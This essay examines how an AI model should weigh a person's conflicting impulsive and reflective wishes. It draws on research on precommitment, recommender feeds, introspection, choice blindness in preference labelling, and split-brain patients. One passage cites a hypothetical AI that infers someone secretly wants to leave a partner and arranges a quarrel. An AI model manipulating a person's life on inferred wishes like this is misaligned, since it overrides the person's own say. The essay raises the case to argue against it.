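Watson preferred to distinguish what a person wants from what she values. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing it. The distinction helps with his case but not with Mara's, because she values her friends at noon as well as at nine. Watson also conceded in 1987 that people can wholeheartedly choose something they don't judge best, perhaps because it is fun. Mara may be doing this when she says, "I know I should write, and I'm going anyway."

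Watson's objection seems right to me on the question of authority, but Mara's second-order wish still gives the assistant good evidence of which changes of mind she expects and which of those she regards as lapses.

### Binding oneself in advance

Like Mara at noon, the people in two examples Schelling described in 1984 gave instructions to somebody else. Some women asked their obstetricians to withhold anaesthesia during labour, and some of them didn't want a gas mask within reach because they knew they would use it. At a cocaine clinic in Denver, a patient could leave a letter confessing to his drug use, which the clinic would send if a random test came back positive. A doctor might address his letter to the board that licensed him.

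Many people would hold the doctor to his letter but hesitate to refuse pain relief to a woman who begs for it during her first labour, though both gave clear instructions beforehand. One difference is that the woman now knows how much labour hurts, which she could only guess at before, whereas the doctor has felt his craving many times and learns nothing new from feeling it again.

Psychiatry has a formal version of this called a self-binding directive, in which a person who has episodes of severe illness asks for treatment during a future episode even if she refuses it then. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed survey answers from 565 people in the UK with bipolar disorder, and 82% endorsed the idea. Most of these supporters said they did so because their thinking becomes distorted in a recognizable way when they are ill. The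 12% who rejected it cited practical problems, human rights, and doubts about whether their thinking when ill was really invalid.

There is less evidence about what the directives achieve. A meta-analysis by Mark de Jong and colleagues (2016) found that advance statements reduced compulsory admissions by 23% across four trials with 1,102 patients. But those trials tested crisis plans and other statements of a patient's wishes, not directives that authorize compulsion.

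The survey supports binding for people who have been through the change before, can describe it, and think it damages their judgement. Mara meets the first two conditions. The third is doubtful, since being tired and wanting to see friends isn't an illness.

### When the impulse is wiser

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty because he believes he is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, but when two men looking for runaways ask who is on his raft, he lies to protect Jim, and afterwards he blames his own weakness. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the episode in 1974 to argue that sympathy can be better than principle. An AI that sided with Huck's considered judgement would have helped him return Jim to slavery.

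That is a strong reason not to treat reflection as a guide to what is right. It is weaker evidence about what Huck wants, because an AI could refuse to help him for Jim's sake without deciding which part of Huck was really Huck. Nomy Arpaly's (2000) example of Emily is closer to Mara's situation. Emily has always believed she should get a doctorate in chemistry, but in graduate school she becomes restless and sad. Her feelings respond to good reasons for leaving that she has never put into words. One day she quits on impulse, thinking she is being irrational. Arpaly thinks Emily acts more rationally than she would have by staying, and an assistant that kept her in the program would have served her badly.

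The economists Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl object that their profession takes sides inconsistently. When a preference changes because a reward is now close, economists usually call the later preference a temptation and side with the earlier one, but when it changes because the person's state has changed, such as when she gets hungry, they usually side with the later one. In one experiment, office workers chose a snack a week before they would eat it, and those who were hungry when they chose picked unhealthy snacks more often. The standard explanation is that they mistakenly projected their present hunger onto the following week.

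Krügel and Uhl suggest that people who repeatedly make choices they later regret may be disagreeing with their later selves rather than mispredicting what they will want. Someone might order salad for tomorrow, wish at lunch that she had ordered meat, and then order salad again. She would have to be very forgetful to keep making the same wrong prediction. She may instead expect to want meat and be trying to overrule that preference.

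Between noon and nine, dinner gets closer and Mara gets lonelier and more tired. Economists usually favour the preference she had at noon if she changed her mind because dinner was closer, and the one she has at nine if she did so because of her state. An observer can rarely tell which explanation is right, so Krügel and Uhl would rather leave people to manage themselves. This is a good argument against an assistant deciding on its own that dinner is a temptation. The argument is weaker when Mara has asked for help, although an assistant that enforced her request at nine would still be taking one side.

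Reflective wishes may themselves come from unconscious motives. In 2009, Wei Dai proposed a toy model in which an unconscious "master" wants health, sex, status and power. The master can't act directly, so it controls a conscious "slave" by giving it pleasure and pain and by rewriting some of its values. A number theorist might suddenly decide that mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics, sincerely believing in the cause, because the master has found a better route to status.

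Dai asks whose preferences an AI should extract from an agent made up of a master and a slave. The slave's goals could be mere means to the master's, like those of a subroutine. However, the slave is the conscious one, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. But its values keep changing, so the result would depend on when the AI extracted them. The AI could also compromise between the two, though Dai is unsure what would justify that.

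Commenters replied that the master looks a lot like evolution, whose "aims" no one is obliged to serve, and that the master has no coherent plan outside the environment we evolved in. Dai also said that the model leaves out weakness of will, so it can't explain Mara's evening. But the model does undermine the idea that her reflective side is an impartial judge. Her ambition at noon may come from a drive for status as much as her wish for dinner comes from loneliness. This removes one reason for ranking the ambition higher, though it doesn't discredit the ambition, since every desire has some cause.

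### What a platform learns from impulses

The case for the reflective side looks stronger when a company trains its system on people's impulses. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that tries to benefit its users but can see only how long they stay. They compare it to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

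Each user in the model has two decision-makers. "System 2" looks ahead and decides whether to visit. "System 1" reacts to each item. If the item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

Suppose Mara watches short videos. While system 2 is interested, each video is worth 1.5 points to it, and the time would be worth 1 point elsewhere, so she gains 0.5 points. After each video there is a one-in-ten chance that system 2 loses interest, so she watches ten worthwhile videos on average. Any further video is worth nothing to system 2 and still takes time worth 1 point elsewhere, so she loses 1 point. If *p* is the chance that a video gets system 1 to keep watching, she watches *p*/(1 − *p*) of these extra videos on average.

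| Chance that a video hooks her | Videos per visit | Benefit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that maximizes viewing will raise *p* to 5/6, where Mara watches the most and gains nothing. If it raises *p* any further, she quits altogether, even though engagement had only risen until then. If the platform had instead found videos with no hook that kept system 2 interested for fifteen items on average, she would also watch fifteen, but her benefit would be 7.5, so session length alone can't distinguish the two cases.

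If the videos that tempt system 1 are also somewhat better, her benefit can rise with *p* at first. For example, if each video's value is 1.5 + 0.4*p*, her benefit peaks at 6 points when *p* is one-half. Maximizing viewing would still push *p* to about 0.9, where she would watch almost nineteen videos and gain nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. The extra videos count as a pure loss only because they give system 1's enjoyment no weight. We can therefore use their model to explain how a platform can fail the reflective side, but not to decide whether that side should prevail.

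### How much work it takes to steer the algorithm

Users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model can only stay or leave, but in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, a user's reflective side can also teach the algorithm what to offer. It first chooses a policy about which recommendations to accept. The algorithm then learns that policy and responds with whatever will keep users engaged longest. The impulsive side still decides how long each engagement lasts.

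Suppose the listener who wants calm music at work, but stays three times as long with a favourite artist, values calm music at 10 points per recommendation and the artist at 9. Suppose also that most other listeners want the artist, so the service offers the artist first whatever she does. If she refuses, she loses 9 points now and gains 1 point on each later recommendation, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than ten recommendations ahead, counting the first. The paper calls this minimum horizon the burden of alignment. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the artist, and the algorithm in effect trains her.

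She has to look furthest ahead when the tempting option is nearly as good as the one she prefers. If the artist were worth only 5 points, she would need to look just two recommendations ahead.

A signal that takes a little effort to send lowers the burden. Suppose the service adds a "not now" button that takes her 1 point of effort to press. The algorithm can learn from the click, so she no longer has to refuse the artist every time. She can accept a third of the time and still make the artist no more profitable to the service than calm music. She now loses 7 points on the first step instead of 9, and the horizon she needs falls from ten to eight. A click that took less effort would help her even more.

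The model assumes that she knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the algorithm understands her policy perfectly, so real listeners probably have a harder time.

### Experiments with feeds

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested a recommender designed to serve people's reflective side. They trained one model to predict which news articles people would actually want to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. The first tended to pick an article about a paternity scandal, while the second tended to pick one with personal finance tips. Of 6,488 participants, 2,504 received one model's choice when the two models disagreed about what to recommend them.

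| Measure | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

This is good evidence that the two targets differ and that people notice the difference. It can't show which target is right, because the result depends on the measure. The scandal scores higher on enjoyment, while "better off" is the kind of question the reflective side answers. Willingness to come back is better evidence because it matters to both sides, but the difference on that measure is small.

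In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied the feeds of 806 Twitter users. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

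Overall, users liked the tweets the algorithm chose very slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's political tweets, by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75, and its tweets in general expressed more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by what the user had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Even on reflection, people seem to prefer not to hear from opponents. However, nobody used the re-ranked feed, and a platform choosing from thousands of posts rather than twenty might find civil opponents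 whom users would welcome.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports contrary evidence on that question. Feeds that young adults assembled for themselves resembled the engagement-maximizing feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did, yet contained a similar amount of material from across the political divide. Many interviewees were political independents, which may help explain this result.

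A third audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but posts that the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with them (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched users' stated values, but replies matched them poorly and, for Democrats, slightly contradicted them. X has reportedly weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

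Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more such posts, though they haven't tested this causally. If they are right, part of the problem has little to do with a divided self. Someone who argues with a post she finds cruel may be acting on her values, and the algorithm wrongly counts her reply as a sign that she wants to see similar posts.

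### More than two sides

All of this work sorts a person's wishes into two groups, but in *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran describe four layers. The first two are short-term wants, which concern comfort, pleasure and relief, and instrumental goals, which concern the means to some outcome. Above these are commitments to being a certain kind of person, and then abstract values such as security, achievement and benevolence. Kanwal and Tran place Frankfurt's higher-order preferences in the third layer, with the commitments.

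Mara's wish for dinner looks impulsive at the lowest layer, but she may also be committed to being a loyal friend, and she may value benevolence as much as achievement. Her ambition has a lowest layer too, since she enjoys a good evening's writing. In that case, the conflict between book and dinner exists at every layer, and the assistant can't resolve it by siding with the reflective part.

In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a language model to follow either side of such a conflict. They give it the same scenario twice, once with a preference such as taking risks and once with the opposite preference, and train it on the right answer for each. When they trained a small model on one side only, it chose correctly 85% of the time when told to follow that side and 35% when told to follow the other. Training on pairs raised these figures to 88% and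 82%.

A model like this could assist Mara well at both noon and nine, but somebody still has to tell it which preference to follow. Wang and colleagues can also have it infer the preference from a few of the user's past choices, but this would tend to favour whichever side of Mara had made most of them.

### What the developers tell their assistants

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and that Claude should not do this. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they benefit and not out of compulsion. Under the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The constitution also says that Claude should lean towards a person's autonomy when their choice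 is legal and endangers only themselves.

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec that tells its models to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional dependence. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company said it measures success less by how much time people spend than by whether they do what they came to do. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions.

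Both companies therefore side with the reflective part when their own products tempt the impulsive one. This is the easiest case, because a company that profits from someone's impulses has little basis for claiming that it respects her choices. Mara's assistant has no stake in whether she writes or goes out, so it can't use that argument to decide which of her two requests to follow.

### Mara's two requests

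At nine, the assistant should remind Mara once of what she asked for at noon and why, and ask whether anything has changed. If she still says "stop", it should stop. She may know something she didn't know at noon, as the woman in labour does, and if she is making a mistake, she loses only one evening's pages. Ignoring the noon request entirely would also be wrong, because Mara was asking for at least a reminder.

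If she wants more than a reminder, she can say so in advance, for example by asking the assistant to block her messages and wait fifteen minutes before obeying an instruction to unblock them. The best time to agree on this is after several such evenings, when she knows how the change feels from both sides. She should be able to cancel the arrangement on any ordinary afternoon and get out of it at once in an emergency.

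The assistant can help Mara judge whether the arrangement is working by asking her about the evenings when it let her go and the evenings when it held her to the book. If she regretted seven of ten evenings when it let her go and two of ten when it held her, that would be a reason to keep the delay or lengthen it. If she regretted six of the ten evenings when it held her, the delay would be helping her little. The assistant should sometimes ask on her way home from dinner as well as at her desk the next morning, when she has much in common with Mara at noon. If her answers depend on where she is when she gives them, the assistant has no neutral version of her to rely on, and it should leave the decision at nine to her.

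## Should what a person says count as what the whole person wants?

When an assistant asks Mara how her evenings went, the answer comes from whatever part of her does the talking. The assistant could have two reasons to act on that answer. It may be good evidence of what she wants. It may also have authority, meaning that the assistant should respect it even if it is poor evidence.

Consent shows the difference between taking a person's words as evidence of what she wants and taking them as permission. Suppose a friend offers to book a table for a dinner Mara is dreading, and she says yes. Her answer is poor evidence that she wants to go, but it gives the friend permission to book. Similarly, a surgeon who feels sure a patient would be glad of an operation still can't operate if the patient refuses. Experiments showing that people misdescribe their own minds therefore bear much more on whether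 their words are good evidence than on whether those words give or withhold permission.

### What people can report about their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiments of this kind. In one, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it. In another, students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand, or because their mothers used it.

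People also blamed things that had made no difference. When students watched a film while a power saw ran outside the room, 55% said the noise had lowered their ratings, but it hadn't. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an outsider would.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), John Adair and Barry Spinner called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that such pressures undermine the pair's data. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study tested whether people know the causes of a decision, which is different from being aware of making it. A shopper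 might know that she compared the pairs and chose the last one without knowing why it looked better.

Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. That exception covers much of what an assistant needs to know. Mara could be right that she wants to see her friends even if she is wrong about why.

Recent evidence is more favorable to self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. Some made 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine features, such as size or quality of plot, and then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for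 films, whereas decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Other participants saw all of one person's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights, but they did worse than the person who had made them.

That task suited introspection, because it listed the features and the instructions told people to notice how they were choosing. A study of how parents choose schools, *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, found less self-knowledge. Parents' ratings of each feature's importance correlated on average only 0.39 with the weights their choices revealed, and using their stated weights would have changed about 16% of their choices.

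### Accepting a choice one didn't make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give a person the other photograph before asking why they had chosen it. People objected to only 13% of these swaps, and often gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that people noticed more often when experimenters reversed their answers to moral questions, but still objected at the time to only a third to a half of the reversals. In other experiments, people's later choices of faces and their voting intentions moved towards the answers they had wrongly accepted as their own.

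Some of this apparent blindness is politeness or confusion. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. People reported 56% of the swaps at the time, and the total rose to 92% after the researchers explained the trick. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't reported. Nine of the ten people who never objected during the experiment said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

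When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces instead, these figures were 60% and 72%, so some of the failures to notice are probably real. An earlier experiment with faces in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had a similar gap. People reported only 17% of swaps immediately, but three-quarters of the participants mentioned a swap then or when the experimenters later asked about problems.

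If an assistant misstates a person's request, the error may go uncorrected because the person doesn't notice it, or notices and keeps quiet. If it wrongly tells Mara that she asked to spend every evening this week writing, she may assume she must have. Showing her the exact words of her request would be safer.

### When giving reasons changes the answer

Asking people to explain themselves can also change what they say they want. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams. The ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with those of trained experts among students who hadn't analysed their reasons, but 0.11 among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. A second study, of 243 students choosing university courses, also found that analysing reasons moved choices away from expert opinion.

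Disagreeing with experts about jam isn't much of a mistake, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, judged people's choices by their own later satisfaction. They asked about half of 43 women to explain what they thought of each poster on offer, then let all of them take one home. Of those who gave no reasons, 95% took a Monet or a Van Gogh, compared with 64% of those who gave reasons. The rest took humorous posters, mostly of cats. About three weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choices. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people asked for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, and that their original tastes later return.

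Ben Newell and David Shanks interpret the jam study more narrowly in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they may have mixed up the tastes. Five students who gave their reasons right after tasting each jam agreed more closely with the experts, though five is too few to prove much.

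The evidence is weak for a bolder claim, that people make complex choices better while distracted. In an early experiment, 60% of distracted people chose the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated. Several teams couldn't reproduce the effect, and in a study of almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option regardless of how they decided.

The evidence suggests that an assistant should ask Mara which evening she would like before asking her why, particularly when an evening's appeal is hard to describe. She can easily say that a chapter is due on Friday, but may find it harder to say what she gets from sitting in a noisy restaurant with old friends. The evidence gives the assistant no reason to prefer her unconsidered answers in general.

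### The press secretary

The evolutionary psychologist Robert Kurzban argues that the part of the mind that speaks is like a government's press secretary. A press secretary doesn't make policy and may not know the real reasons for it, but has to present it well. Ignorance can help, because someone who doesn't know about an embarrassing motive can deny it sincerely. On this theory, natural selection shaped our explanations of ourselves to impress other people more than to be accurate.

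The theory fits the invented reasons in choice-blindness experiments, and its supporters also cite split-brain patients who explain actions that their speaking hemisphere didn't start. But someone honestly guessing at her own motives would also give plausible reasons, and praising the knit of a stocking doesn't raise a speaker's status much. Better evidence for the press-secretary theory would be errors that flatter the speaker or change with the audience.

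In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit describes the conscious, narrating part of the mind as a rider on a much larger elephant, and says it spends much of its effort keeping track of social rules. An AI that learned only from this part might mostly learn social norms and ideas that spread easily, and Kulveit thinks such values would be "not 'fully human'". Many of a person's preferences may be wishes to have preferences that suit the people around her. Kulveit therefore suggests studying how to learn from, say, five people who interact closely, instead of from one person.

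If Kulveit is right, an assistant should give more weight to a statement that goes against what sounds respectable. Suppose the assistant thinks Mara is equally likely to prefer writing or seeing friends tonight. If she prefers writing, she will say so 90% of the time. If she prefers seeing friends, she will still say "writing" 60% of the time, because it sounds more serious. When she says "writing", the chance that she prefers writing rises only from 50% to 60%. When she says "friends", the chance that she prefers seeing friends rises from 50% to 80%.

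Kulveit presents the rider's preoccupation with social rules only as a plausible guess. A value can also come from society and still be Mara's own. She probably learned from other people that she should finish what she starts, but she learned to be loyal to her friends the same way. Social pressure affects her behaviour too, since she sometimes goes to dinner because people expect her. If she praises hard work to her editor but says something else when she is alone with the assistant, that would be a reason to doubt what she told her editor. If she says the same to everyone, including people who would think less of her for it, the press-secretary theory gives little reason to doubt her.

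### The case for listening

Speech has an advantage over other evidence because the assistant can ask follow-up questions. If Mara leaves a dinner early, her behaviour doesn't show whether she was bored, tired or worried about her chapter. Armstrong and Mindermann proved more generally that the same behaviour fits many different sets of goals. Mara can say which explanation is right, and she can correct the assistant when it misunderstands her. She can also talk about options she has never had, such as spending a year abroad, which no record of her evenings could cover. Her answers may be wrong, but the assistant can ask again and check them against what she does.

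Mara also makes commitments by speaking. If she promises her editor a chapter by Friday, the editor may rely on it and blame her if it doesn't arrive. An assistant that quietly acted on a wish it had inferred would leave her responsible for something she never decided.

Philosophers call the special standing of people's statements about their own minds "first-person authority", and they disagree about its source. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people learn about themselves in much the same way as they learn about others, but with more evidence. Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people know their own decisions only by interpreting evidence such as their behaviour, feelings and inner speech. The results from the paid observers in Morris and colleagues' studies count against the idea that people learn their own priorities just by watching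 what they choose, but they don't refute Carruthers, because the people choosing also had feelings and inner speech to interpret.

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran bases this authority on the fact that people make up their own minds. If someone asks Mara whether she intends to write tonight, she normally thinks about whether to write rather than searching herself for an intention, and her answer settles what she intends. Victoria McGeer adds that people often make what they say about themselves true by living up to it. After telling everyone that she wants to finish the book, Mara has another reason to behave like someone who does.

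Moran's account of decisions is a good one, but it covers only the things Mara can decide. She can't stop being lonely by announcing that she isn't, and an observant friend may know better than she does whether she is lonely. The account also gives the assistant no reason to prefer her decision at noon to her decision at nine o'clock, because she makes up her mind both times.

### Learning from ratings and dialogue

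Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on people's deliberate answers, even though it doesn't require them to describe their values. People compare the AI's replies, and their comparisons train a reward model that scores new replies.

Wu tested for choice blindness in this setting. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies and explained some of their choices. Four times, the page asking for an explanation showed the reply they had rejected. They objected to only 9% of the swaps. In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels used to train two reward models. Reversing about 16% of the labels for the smaller model, or 33% for the larger, halved the model's average gap between scores for good and bad replies. But reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy, a standard check, by less than one percentage point, so a developer could easily miss the damage.

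The swap in Wu's study came after people had chosen, so it didn't affect their original ratings, and the results don't show that most ratings are wrong. But asking raters to explain their choices would be a poor way to catch recording errors, because many would explain the wrong choice without complaint.

A system could instead help people work out what they think before it learns from them. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried this with 30 people. In the first study, 21 of them judged whether a simulated farmer was behaving respectfully as it picked apples and collected rubbish among its neighbours' orchards. Each person explained a few judgements to a language model. The model guessed which features the person was relying on, suggested others, and asked whether they mattered. People could then revise their criteria and their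 earlier judgements. Each person then labelled 50 new scenarios, and a language model given the whole conversation tried to predict some of those labels.

The version that had seen the reflective dialogue was right 68% of the time (adjusted for how common each label was), compared with 59% for a version that had seen only the person's examples and explanations. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. People in the first study meant different things by "respectful". One cared only whether the farmer stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven criteria.

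Reflection therefore made the learned reward match people's later labels better, but perhaps partly by changing the labels. Eight of the 30 people chose to revise their criteria, and several in the first study said the system's suggestions had altered their idea of respect. Everyone labelled the scenarios after the dialogue, so any influence it had on them would have favoured the reflective model. Blair and colleagues could separate the two effects by also having people label some scenarios beforehand. More talk also isn't always the best source of information. In the car study, a small neural network that learned from 30 of a person's labels, without any conversation, predicted 79% of the others.

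### Three rules for an assistant

Suppose Mara says she wants to write on Friday evenings. The assistant has noticed that she writes almost nothing on Fridays at home, and that she is cheerful for days after seeing her friends. It could treat her statement in three ways.

| Rule | What the assistant does about Friday | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speech decides | Keeps the evening free for writing, as she asked | Neglects wishes she doesn't put into words |
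| Speech is one witness | Weighs her words against everything else, and may accept a dinner invitation for her | Can treat her objections as mistakes |
| Speech has a veto | Tells her what it has noticed and suggests dinner, but drops the idea if she says no | Fails if she doesn't notice or doesn't object |

Treating what a person says as what the whole person wants works well for most requests, because people usually know what they are asking for and can change the request if they don't like the result. It works badly for wishes they never express. If Mara keeps falling asleep at her desk but never mentions being tired, an assistant that only follows instructions will keep scheduling late nights.

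Treating what Mara says as one piece of evidence among others takes the most information into account, and it is the right way to guess what she wants. But as a rule for action, it would allow the kind of behaviour in Kulveit and Hadshar's holiday example, where an AI decides that someone secretly wants to leave a partner and arranges a quarrel. Under this rule, Mara's refusal would count for less as the assistant got better at predicting her. A refusal should limit what others do to her even when they have good reason to think she is mistaken.

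Giving her a veto keeps that limit and still lets the assistant learn from what she does. The assistant can tell her that she has fallen asleep at her desk four times this month and offer to move her writing to the morning. She may not have connected falling asleep with when she writes, and she is free to say no. The veto gives her speaking part a power that her other parts lack, but the assistant can at least bring their wishes to her attention.

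The veto seems the best general rule of the three, as long as the assistant doesn't take silence for agreement. Grassi and colleagues' participants often saw something was wrong and assumed someone had intended it. Mara might likewise see an unfamiliar dinner in her calendar and assume she had agreed to it. The assistant can do small things that are easy to undo, such as muting her phone for an hour, and tell her. It should wait for her to say yes before it turns down an invitation or writes to her editor.

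## Who is the person after the brain's hemispheres are separated?

Giving Mara's words a veto assumes that anything she wants badly enough can reach the part of her that talks. That assumption may fail after split-brain surgery, because usually only one half of the brain can speak, and it may not know what the other half wants. If anyone has parts that are agents in their own right, these patients are the most likely to.

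The operation treats severe epilepsy that drugs don't control. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres, so that seizures can't easily spread between them. The operation is now a rare last resort, though it can work well. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes four patients. Two had no seizures afterwards, a third had 98% fewer drop seizures, which cause sudden falls, and the fourth had 20% fewer.

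Early patients seemed so little changed that the brain researcher Roger Sperry wondered what the corpus callosum was for. According to *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today*, he first operated on cats and monkeys. The animals also seemed normal, so he designed tests that gave information to only one hemisphere.

### Testing one hemisphere at a time

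The human tests rely on how the brain is wired. What a person sees to the left of the point she is looking at goes to her right hemisphere, and what she sees to the right goes to her left hemisphere. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. In a typical test, the patient looks at a dot on a screen while a word or picture appears to one side for about a tenth of a second, too briefly for her to turn her eyes to it.

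In the 1960s, Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga found that patients often said they had seen nothing when a picture appeared on the left, yet could pick out the matching object with the left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient named Joe who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on the left, and whose comments showed that he didn't know why. The same happens with touch. In *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), the neuroscientist Michael Miller says that a patient with a comb in her left hand can't say what it is, but will run it through her hair if asked to use it.

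In the best-known test, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere of a boy they called P.S. and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. His right hand chose a chicken from a set of pictures, and his left hand chose a snow shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, hadn't seen the snow, so it explained the shovel using what it had seen. Gazzaniga called the process that produces such explanations the "interpreter".

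Bekir and colleagues saw something similar in a woman they call TJ. She couldn't arrange four coloured cubes into a square with her right hand, and she said there was something wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and copied five of six patterns correctly. This shows that her eyesight wasn't the problem, though the comparison between hands is anecdotal because she tried only two patterns with her right.

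The choice-blindness experiments showed that people with intact brains also invent reasons for their choices. The split-brain cases add a reason to think the speaker is sincere, because P.S. wasn't hiding the real cause of his choice if his speaking hemisphere never had access to it.

### What P.S. wanted to be

P.S.'s right hemisphere couldn't speak, but it understood language unusually well, so LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, could ask it questions. They would say, for example, "Would you spell the name of your favorite blank?" and flash the missing word on the left. P.S. answered by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. He couldn't say what the missing word was, so his left hemisphere apparently didn't know the question.

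When asked who he was, he spelled "Paul". He spelled "Liz" for his favourite girl and "car" for his favourite hobby. When the missing word was "job", he spelled "automobile race". Shortly afterwards, when asked aloud what he would like to do for a living, he said, "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess", as he often had before.

LeDoux and colleagues concluded that each hemisphere had a sense of self and its own system for setting priorities. The two career answers are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A boy with an intact brain might say racing and, an hour later, drafting, and "I guess" doesn't suggest a settled plan.

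The researchers also had each hemisphere rate 16 words from good to bad, and the right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative. About a month later, each hemisphere rated how much he liked 16 things on a five-point scale. The hemispheres agreed exactly on 12 of them and differed by more than one point only on "dope", which the right hemisphere rated three points higher. The right hemisphere rated drafting one point higher than the left did, so the spelled answer "automobile race" did not reflect a dislike of drafting.

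P.S. was calm on a day when his hemispheres agreed, and aggressive and hard to manage on a day when they didn't. LeDoux and colleagues suspected that the disagreement made him anxious. With so few sessions to compare, a bad day might just as easily have made the ratings more negative. The researchers also warned that P.S. was a special case, who showed what can exist in a right hemisphere rather than what normally does. His epilepsy had begun on the left side at about the age of two, which may be why his right hemisphere had learned so much language.

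### One mind after all?

Forty years later, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, challenged the classic findings. They tested two patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. Both could respond well above chance to things on either side of the screen, with either hand or aloud, including on trials where they felt confident. But they couldn't compare two things on opposite sides. Pinto's team concluded that the operation had split the patients' perception but left one conscious agent.

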